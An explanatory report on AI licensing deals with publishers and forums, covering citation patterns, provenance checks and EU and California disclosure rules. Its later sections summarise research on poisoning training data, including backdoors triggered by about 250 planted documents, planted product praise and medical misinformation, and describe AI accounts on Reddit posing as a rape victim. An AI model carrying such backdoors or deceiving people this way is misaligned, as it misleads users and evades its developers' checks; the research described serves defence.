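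Attribution clauses require a chatbot to credit its source, usually with a link and sometimes with a logo. Canadian news organisations had no such clauses in March 2026, because none had a licensing deal with a major AI company. That month, *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four models with web search about 140 recent Canadian articles. Just over half of the responses linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. ChatGPT named one in 54% of responses and Gemini in 2%. When the researchers asked for sources, the rates of naming one rose to between 74% and 97%, so developers could easily make their models name sources more often. A clause requiring this would bring a newspaper credit and perhaps some readers, but it wouldn't change the rest of the answer.

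Display limits restrict how much of a work a model may reproduce. HarperCollins told authors that its AI licence capped output at 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. The cap protects sales, but if anything it reduces a book's influence, because less of the author's wording reaches readers.

The closest the deals come to giving licensors formal influence over answers is a promise to display their content prominently. Under Axel Springer's agreement, ChatGPT summarises the company's articles, including some otherwise limited to subscribers, according to Reuters' *Global news publisher Axel Springer partners with OpenAI in landmark deal* (2023). A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, quotes an unnamed source as saying that the articles would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results. In 2024 Adweek described a leaked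 pitch in which OpenAI offered publishers "priority placement" in chats. OpenAI said the account contained mischaracterisations and outdated information.

Such promises could give licensors considerable influence over what models say if they are in the signed contracts. Suppose two newspapers cover a pension law, one calling it "reform" and the other "cuts", and the developer has promised to prefer the first. People who ask the model about the law will mostly read summaries of the "reform" article, so the first newspaper influences the answers even though it has no right to approve them.

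Deletion clauses cover material that an owner or user withdraws. In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit said that its licensees connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post. X's standard developer agreement also requires companies to remove deleted posts. Deletion works well for grounding, where a model retrieves text as it answers, but a model trained on an article that wrongly accused a minister of fraud may still associate the minister with fraud after the newspaper retracts the article.

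Some publishers ask for usage reports, and a few in the largest deals require real-time dashboards. Publishers also want to see the questions that led a chatbot to their articles. A health magazine that learns what people ask about diet can write more on the subject, and its work may then appear a little more often in the chatbot's answers. This also lets chatbot users influence what the magazine covers.

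A publisher paid by use also has reason to want an audit, since the developer compiles the usage reports. Neither survey lists audit rights among the common terms, though confidential contracts may include them. Checking how a developer trained on an archive would be harder than checking citations, because the auditor would need access to the training data.

Most known licences last two to six years. OpenAI's agreement with the AP reportedly let the agency reset its terms if another publisher got a better deal. That helps with the price, but a publisher's influence may depend more on what happens to a trained model when the licence ends. Suppose a three-year licence starts in January 2025 and the developer trains a model on the archive in 2026. If the contract only ends access, the developer loses the feed in January 2028 but keeps the model. If the contract instead required the developer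 to withdraw the model on that date, the publisher would be in a much stronger position at renewal, because replacing a model costs far more than losing one archive. A developer would resist such a term for the same reason.

Warner Music obtained something similar in its November 2025 settlement with Suno, which agreed to retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones. But Warner had sued over those models, and a newspaper that licenses its archive without a dispute has much less to bargain with.

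Neither survey describes a text deal that lets a publisher set or veto a model's views. Secret terms could exist, but a veto would be hard to reconcile with the deals OpenAI has already announced, because its partners include the Guardian, Le Monde, Axel Springer and News Corp, which would rarely agree on what ChatGPT should say about taxes or immigration. Kelly writes that Time, Axios and The Atlantic are "shaping AI tools from the inside", by which he means that they test products early and give feedback. They can complain about how a chatbot presents news, but the developer doesn't have to act on their complaints.

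### Film and music companies limit outputs

Entertainment companies have gained more control over what models produce. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video app, and in ChatGPT's image tool. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, and OpenAI promised controls against harmful or illegal content.

According to DoNews' Chinese column *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026), OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, officially to concentrate on robotics and simulating the physical world. The closure ended the arrangement under which Disney had negotiated limits on the product. Wolff and colleagues describe Disney's $1 billion investment in OpenAI as part of the deal, but DoNews reports that Disney never completed the investment.

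By August, Disney had turned to TikTok for fan-made shorts to show on Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November it announced a partnership with Adobe to develop generative models tailored to its own properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). A company that helps build a model for its own characters can influence both the training material and the rules for output, which is far more influence than a newspaper gets by selling its archive.

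Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025. Udio soon stopped letting users download their songs, and the companies planned a 2026 subscription service where people could make and share music but not take it off the platform. Warner signed a similar agreement with Udio in November that let artists choose whether to take part.

These owners can ask for limits on output because people recognise Mickey Mouse or a famous singer's voice, and the law protects characters and, in many places, voices. A newspaper has no comparable right over its opinion of a pension law. The limits also apply only to the licensed property, so a rule against showing Mickey Mouse with a cigarette would not affect ChatGPT's answers about how Disney treats its staff.

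### How often chatbots cite their partners

Chatbots seem to cite some licensors unusually often. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from a site where people compared answers from 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations led to news outlets. For OpenAI's models, 67.3% of news citations went to 20 outlets, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Eleven of OpenAI's top 20, including the AP, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, belonged to publishers with which it had announced deals, but Yang did not test whether licences mattered.

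In Germany, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues tested directly for a licensing effect in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*. They compared answers from ChatGPT's website with answers from the API that other companies' software uses, to see where Axel Springer's outlets appeared. The Decoder reported their figures, which come from more than 24,000 answers over five weeks.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools with personalisation switched off and analysed over 2,500 links (*Revealed*, 2026). The largest sample comes from two companies, Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of AI search. They matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 against known licences (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, 2026).

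| Research | Partners in answers from OpenAI's models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | 11 partner sites got 39% of news citations | At most 12% from Google's models and 9% from Perplexity's |
| Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues | Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de got about 13% of references on the website | 2% through the API |
| IPPR | The Guardian appeared in 58% of answers | 53% of Gemini's answers |
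| Press Ranger and OtterlyAI | Partners' cited pages got 10.2 citations each | 6.9 for pages from publishers without an OpenAI licence |

The first row adds up Yang's published shares. Some of the 11 sites don't appear in the other companies' top 20, so the comparison uses the highest share each could have had without making the top 20.

Fink & Fuchs' *The new gatekeepers* summarises another German study, which found an even stronger preference. The think tank Agora sent 675 prompts about current news to five AI systems. ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. The other four systems most often cited public broadcasters, whose articles are free to read.

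A source that chatbots favour can get a very large share of attention. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in IPPR's test, an average of 34% of each tool's news citations went to a single brand. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (Nielsen, 2026) uses IPPR's results to calculate how unevenly AI tools spread their citations, and concludes that finding news through these tools is much more concentrated than finding it in other ways.

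*Web search in Latin America* (2026) partly supports this. It measures the "effective number" of news outlets, meaning how many outlets would give the same diversity if a system cited each equally often. For local users within one country, the number was 16 for GPT-4o, 24 for Google and 54 for Bing. But Grok 3 scored 42, well above Google, so narrow sourcing isn't inevitable in a chatbot.

If a developer favoured its partners, users might not do much to correct it. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the answer people preferred and the political leaning or quality of its news sources, so the developer would probably not lose many users.

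### Whether licences cause the difference

A partner might appear often because the developer favours it, because its articles are easier to get, or because it was already prominent. IPPR's figures for the Guardian fit the last explanation fairly well, since the newspaper appeared almost as often in Gemini, where its licence with OpenAI could not have helped. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited Reuters more than any other news source, with 22.8% of news citations, although OpenAI had not announced a deal with it.

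The German comparison is harder to explain by popularity alone. ChatGPT's website favoured well-known outlets in general, but the share of public broadcasters among its sources was less than three times as high as through the API (34.6% compared with 12.2%), while the share of the two Axel Springer sites was more than six times as high. OpenAI doesn't explain why the website and the API differ. The licence may apply only to the website, or the website may use a different search system that happens to rank welt.de highly.

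Press Ranger and OtterlyAI's figures are the weakest evidence of a preference, despite the huge sample. OpenAI has mostly signed with prominent English-language publishers, and the two companies haven't published how they chose comparable publishers without licences. They also sell products for getting noticed by AI. Because they counted citations per cited page, their result doesn't cover articles that ChatGPT never cited. Publishers that license content to Google did slightly worse than others in AI Overviews, and Perplexity's partners did about the same as others on Perplexity. If licences generally increased prominence, those publishers should have gained too.

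OpenAI's own search index does not seem to favour licensees. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports no difference in how the index served licensed and unlicensed sites. This finding doesn't rule out a preference for licensees when the model selects which retrieved pages to use.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) showed how easily this later choice can change. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, always with the same search results for a given question. In some trials, the model also had a stored note about the user. A note that expressed a preference for a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points.

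A chatbot may cite the Financial Times partly because it has stored a note that the user likes it. IPPR avoided this problem by switching personalisation off in its test. Hagar's experiment also suggests how a developer could favour a partner. If one sentence about the user can move a publisher into the top three, a similar sentence in the developer's instructions might do the same, though Hagar tested only notes about users.

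Blocked crawlers explain some of the largest differences in citations. IPPR found no BBC citations from ChatGPT or Gemini, but the BBC appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and in 52.5% of the 61 AI Overviews Google produced. The BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its articles, and OpenAI told City AM that it respects that choice (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC had blocked its crawlers.

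*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did. Yet Claude answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. Models scored only 51% to 61% in a follow-up test without web search, so Claude must usually have found the facts on other sites. Free-form answers were less accurate, but keeping Claude off the BBC's website clearly didn't keep the BBC's facts out of Claude's answers.

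Paywalls also do little to stop models from covering a story. Bridgman and Owen found that the models covered the content of 64% of paywalled Canadian stories and 70% of free ones. When they covered a paywalled story, it was usually because another outlet had a free version. A licence therefore gives a newspaper the most influence over stories that nobody else has, such as its own investigations, and less over news that a chatbot can get from almost any outlet, such as a central bank's interest rate decision.

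The evidence suggests that at least one licensor, Axel Springer in Germany, has practical influence over what models say, but the cause could be either a preference for licensees or easier access to their articles. A better test would compare a publisher's citations before and after a deal. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. Researchers who had recorded which Brazilian sources ChatGPT cited before the settlement could check whether Folha's share rose afterwards. They would also need to compare Folha with newspapers that unblocked OpenAI's crawler without signing a deal, because a licence may both create a preference and make articles easier to access.

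### Whether chatbots cite partners accurately

Chatbot citations help a newspaper less if they credit its articles to another publisher. In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools extracts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

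Licences did not reliably improve how accurately the tools identified and cited publishers' articles. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten extracts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner Hearst had a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of ten extracts from its partner, the Texas Tribune.

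Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said that the AI companies intended to show partners' work accurately but hadn't committed to being right every time. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and identifying an extract is an unusual task. The tools have also improved since then, so the error rates are probably out of date. But the test shows that these partners were not getting accurate attribution, whatever their contracts required.

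### Whether publishers go easier on developers

The deals could also give developers influence over licensors. A newspaper that earns money from OpenAI may hesitate to investigate it, especially if its newsroom depends on OpenAI's software. Early access to new models adds to the problem, because a developer can withdraw that access more easily than it can break a contract.

Research on advertising shows that this concern is reasonable. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers published less about the safety recalls of car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and that the effect was larger for more serious recalls. But pressure from a paying company doesn't affect every newsroom equally. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) found that three personal finance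 magazines were more likely to recommend their advertisers' mutual funds, but found no such pattern in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal.

A licence could put more or less pressure on a publisher than advertising does. An advertiser can cancel next month's campaign after a hostile article, whereas a developer usually owes a fixed fee for several years. The pressure would be greatest near renewal, or where much of the fee depends on use and the developer controls how often its chatbot uses the articles. It also depends on the size of the payment. News Corp's AI income is small compared with its total revenue. At People Inc., Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of licensing and other revenue in a single quarter, Davies reports.

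Publishers reply that their business and editorial departments are separate. Vox Media's articles about OpenAI carry a notice that discloses the partnership and says its reporting "remains editorially independent". Some of the publishers' coverage of OpenAI supports this. On the day The Atlantic announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, it published an article by one of its technology editors headlined "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI". In March 2025, ten months after News Corp signed with OpenAI, its Wall Street Journal ran a long and unflattering account of Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive.

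These examples show that partners can still criticise OpenAI, but nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to commission. Researchers could better estimate any effect by comparing how partners and other outlets covered the same incidents, before and after the deals, much as the recall study compared coverage of the same defects.

The recall study also found less bias where newspapers competed for readers. Competition probably limits bias in coverage of big national stories, because a partner that ignored a scandal at OpenAI would lose the story to a competitor. Bias is more of a concern in local news. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios newsrooms in four American cities. If an AI company planned a data centre near one of those cities, few other reporters might be there to cover it.

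## Whether the origin and integrity of licensed data can be guaranteed

A developer that pays for a forum's posts wants to know their provenance, which is the record of where they came from, who made them and on what terms others may use them. It also wants to know whether they have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them, or planted anything in them to mislead, since their stated origin. Existing tools can guarantee a good deal about both, but only from the moment the forum records a post.

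### One batch of forum posts

If a forum sells a developer the million posts that its users wrote in October 2026, a full guarantee of the posts' origin and integrity would cover every step from their writers to the trained model.

The forum first attaches a record to each post, listing the account, the time, any edits and the terms the user had accepted. The terms need a date because platforms change them. The record is only as reliable as the forum's own logs, and it identifies the account but not the person using it.

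Next, the forum computes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. If the developer hashes the delivered file and gets the forum's string, it has exactly the file the forum hashed.

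If a user deletes a post, the remaining file no longer matches a single hash of the whole batch. The forum can instead hash each post, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A million posts take 20 rounds of pairing, so the forum can prove that a particular post was in the batch by supplying 20 hashes, without revealing the other posts.

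Anyone can compute a hash, so the forum also signs the final hash with a secret key. The developer checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key approved the batch, but it can't show whether that was the forum or someone who stole the key.

The developer then filters the posts, perhaps removing 300,000 as duplicates or spam, and keeps a log. If the log includes the filtering rules, the software version and a hash of the remaining 700,000 posts, an auditor with the original batch can run the same software and check whether the hashes match.

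Finally, for each version of its model, the developer lists the hash of every dataset it used and how often it repeated each dataset. But the developer writes this list itself and could leave something out. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that developers save copies of a model during training. A verifier could then repeat parts of the training and check that the listed data leads from one copy to the next. The verifier would need the data and a lot of computing power, and no leading developer appears to offer outsiders such a check.

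| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Which account posted the text, when and on what terms, if the forum's logs are right | Who was using the account |
| Hash | The text has not changed since the forum hashed it | Whether it was misleading from the start |
| Signature | Someone with the forum's key supplied the batch | Who wrote the posts |
| Filtering log | What the developer removed, and by which rules | Whether the rules were sensible |
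| Link to the model | Which batches the developer says it used | Whether the list is complete, unless someone repeats the training |

Suppose a mattress company paid for one of the posts, in which a chatbot posing as a customer says the mattress cured her back pain. The post is untrue, insincere and not written by a person, but it passes every check. The record correctly names the account, the hash and signature are valid, and the developer's log and list are accurate.

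Integrity checks are still worth having. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) examined image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so a stranger could have taken them over and changed the pictures. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images in one collection would have cost $60 in 2022. Checking the pictures against recorded hashes would expose such changes, but it would also reject pictures that their owners had merely resized.

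### Missing and wrong licences

Public datasets often have missing or incorrect licence information. In *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. Many of the errors made a dataset look freer to use than its creator intended. The auditors cut the share without a licence to about 30% by reading the original papers and web pages, so much of the missing information existed but had been lost when people copied the data.

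Even a correct licence on a dataset may not be enough, because the dataset's makers may have built it from other datasets with stricter terms. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used software to trace such sources. Of 2,852 popular datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still appeared to allow it after the researchers had checked everything that went into them. The software's legal judgements will include some mistakes, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

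A direct contract with a forum or newspaper avoids most of this copying. But it can't supply rights the seller lacks, as Meta found when it tried to license books.

### How few planted documents can matter

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

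Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The behaviour here was harmless: the model produced gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

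Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 36 million. Nobody has publicly shown that 250 documents would work at that scale.

The number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the corpus. This may be because, if a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, the planted documents are the only text containing it, however big the rest of the corpus is. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. They got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one added during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests.

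The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued to train a model on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. Post-training may also weaken backdoors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after post-training, but they had poisoned 0.1% of the training data, a far larger share.

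Planting an opinion in a model is also very different from planting a backdoor. To make a model prefer one aircraft manufacturer to another, planted text has to compete with everything else in the training data about both. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this kind of attack, in which someone leaves comments on other people's web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them.

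They first estimated how many such comments would reach the training data, simulating the insertions to avoid disturbing real sites. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters they used.

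The filters did not work as a defence because they removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were malicious. Only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments survived. Rewriting the text with another model removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false or slanted claims in place.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of planted praise for one of two competing companies, and the models came to favour that company. After ordinary instruction training, less than 15% of the effect remained in the larger models, compared with about 40% in the smallest. This is good news for developers of large models, but the researchers planted a fixed share of the tokens. The smallest share they used, 0.001%, would be 150 million tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus.

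According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), general damage, measured by how well a model predicts clean text, grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted tokens, and the model's sensitivity to corruption also changes with its size and as training goes on. A small amount of random junk in a licensed feed therefore does little harm to a large model, but a few hundred documents aimed at one phrase could do much more and would be harder to notice.

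Ordinary tests may also miss the effects of false claims about a single subject in the training data. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful medical answers but scored as well as a clean model on standard benchmarks. Checking its answers against a structured database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. No such database exists for judgments like whether a hotel is pleasant or a pension law is fair.

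### Manipulation inside forums and news feeds

People already plant misleading text in licensed sources, usually to influence human readers. For about four months from November 2024, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Google and OpenAI were paying for access to Reddit's posts at the time, so the data they received presumably included the comments.

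Advertisers have a more lasting motive. In 2024, 404 Media described ReplyGuy, a service that found relevant Reddit conversations and used AI to recommend customers' products in them. Such comments already helped advertisers reach people who found Reddit through Google, and they become more useful when a chatbot repeats them as the experience of ordinary buyers. An honest review and a paid one can have identical wording, so software that examines only the text can't tell them apart.

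Reddit nevertheless seems to contain less machine-written text than some of its competitors. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on posts from several platforms. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts classified as AI-generated rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium and 39% on Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so most of the 1.3% were probably false positives. The figures are two years old, and the software may miss text from newer models.

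Publishers' editors do not always catch fabricated or machine-written text. In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider withdrew articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who apparently did not exist and whose work appeared to be machine-written. Business Insider later removed about 40 essays with suspect bylines. The owners of both publications, Condé Nast and Axel Springer, were licensing their content to OpenAI. A few months earlier, the Chicago Sun-Times had printed a summer reading list in which most of the books were invented. The list came from a syndication company owned by Hearst, which also licensed content to OpenAI.

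*AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) estimates that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers. Russell and colleagues read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. AI-written articles, such as automated weather reports, can be accurate. But a developer that pays for human writing, partly to avoid training on other models' output, may be getting AI-written text instead.

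Propaganda networks may be targeting chatbots directly. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, often with a warning. Most of these references came in answers to questions so specific that few reliable sites had covered them.

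NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to spread, so its results show what can happen in a bad case. The second study is probably closer to ordinary use. Both are more about what chatbots find when they search than what they learned in training. As far as anyone knows, the sites don't license data to any leading developer, but their material can reach a source that does. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found almost 2,000 links to the network in Wikipedia.

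### Whether a licensed feed is safer than a crawl

No published study appears to have compared poisoning through a licensed feed with poisoning through a crawl of the same site, so any comparison has to be inferred from how feeds and crawls work.

A licensed feed protects better against tampering in transit than crawling does. The developer knows who supplied the data and can require hashes and signatures, so an attacker can't substitute a fake copy of the site. The platform can also supply information that a crawler doesn't see, such as an account's age or whether moderators have banned it. These signals help detect covert accounts because they don't depend on how the text reads.

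A feed offers much less protection against users who post misleading material openly. The forum accepts, signs and delivers their posts like everyone else's. Huffman said in May 2025 that Reddit would use outside services to check that its users were human. These checks would make large numbers of fake accounts more expensive, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's text or take money for a recommendation. Stricter identity checks would also put off people who use Reddit because they can discuss an illness or a bad employer anonymously.

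Buying data can even increase the risk if the developer trusts it too much. The developer might skip its usual filters for paid text, or repeat the text, along with any planted posts, several times in midtraining. Fine-tuning deserves the most care because Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples was decisive there too. A fine-tuning dataset is also small enough for people to check much of it by hand.

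If a developer waits a month before training on a batch of posts, moderators and readers have time to find some of the fake ones, and the forum can send a corrected version. Waiting is impractical for grounding, because people want today's posts. A planted comment can therefore reach a chatbot's users within hours through a live feed, although the chatbot can stop using it once the forum deletes it.

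A licensed archive from an edited newspaper is probably safer than a crawl of unknown sites, and old articles are safer than new ones because their authors had no reason to write for chatbots. A live feed from an open forum is safer than a crawl while the data is in transit, but the forum is no safer as a source.

### What the EU and California require

People outside a company can't check the origin or integrity of its licensed data without knowing what data it used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

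Developers must fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". It covers public datasets, crawled websites, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, large developers should list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. For licensed text, they need only state whether they have commercial agreements with rights holders and what types of content these cover, so they don't have to name licensors such as Reddit or the AP. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad size ranges when the group had asked for precise amounts.

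The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The prospect of fines seems to have prompted some developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. By 7 August, the research group AIAL had found 39 summaries from all developers, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL's live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since listed 80 summaries, which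 it grades from A+ to F. Summaries are apparently missing for another 46 models.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 (Pleias) | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

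Pleias helped build Common Corpus, and the makers of Apertus released a model that others can reproduce, so neither had much to hide. Their grades show that a small organisation can complete the form well, but they don't show that OpenAI could do so without any disadvantage.

The other summaries have gaps that matter for provenance. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form has a space for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. Microsoft described some actions it "may" take to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it took them. The researchers also had trouble finding some summaries. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol.

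The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores the requests can be fined. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary.

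Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies or open models. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition. No such case has become public.

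Californian summaries of training data are no more specific than European ones. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018 and lists its sources as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, so an illustrator can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI used her drawings.

This lack of detail can make it hard for an owner to show in court that a model was trained on its work. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's highest court in November on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Gemini had been trained on the publisher's articles, and treated the questions about training as hypothetical. He did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions. Unlike the training data, which only Google knows, the chatbot's answers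 are visible to anyone.

Even a lawsuit may not produce a full list of the works used to train a model. In a copyright case in California, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

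In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) thinks that even complete lists would not be enough because they don't show why a developer chose one source over another. Outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide which pages to collect first. He cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-connected institutional sites in English. In the forum example, an outsider could know that a filter removed 300,000 posts without knowing why anyone wrote the filter that way.

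### Trade secrets

Developers object that disclosing details about their data would help competitors. xAI sued California over its training data law at the end of December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." xAI also argues that the law is too vague, takes its property without compensation, and forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. In a later filing, it added that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources.

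In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. xAI has published a summary, but like OpenAI's, it names only broad groups of data.

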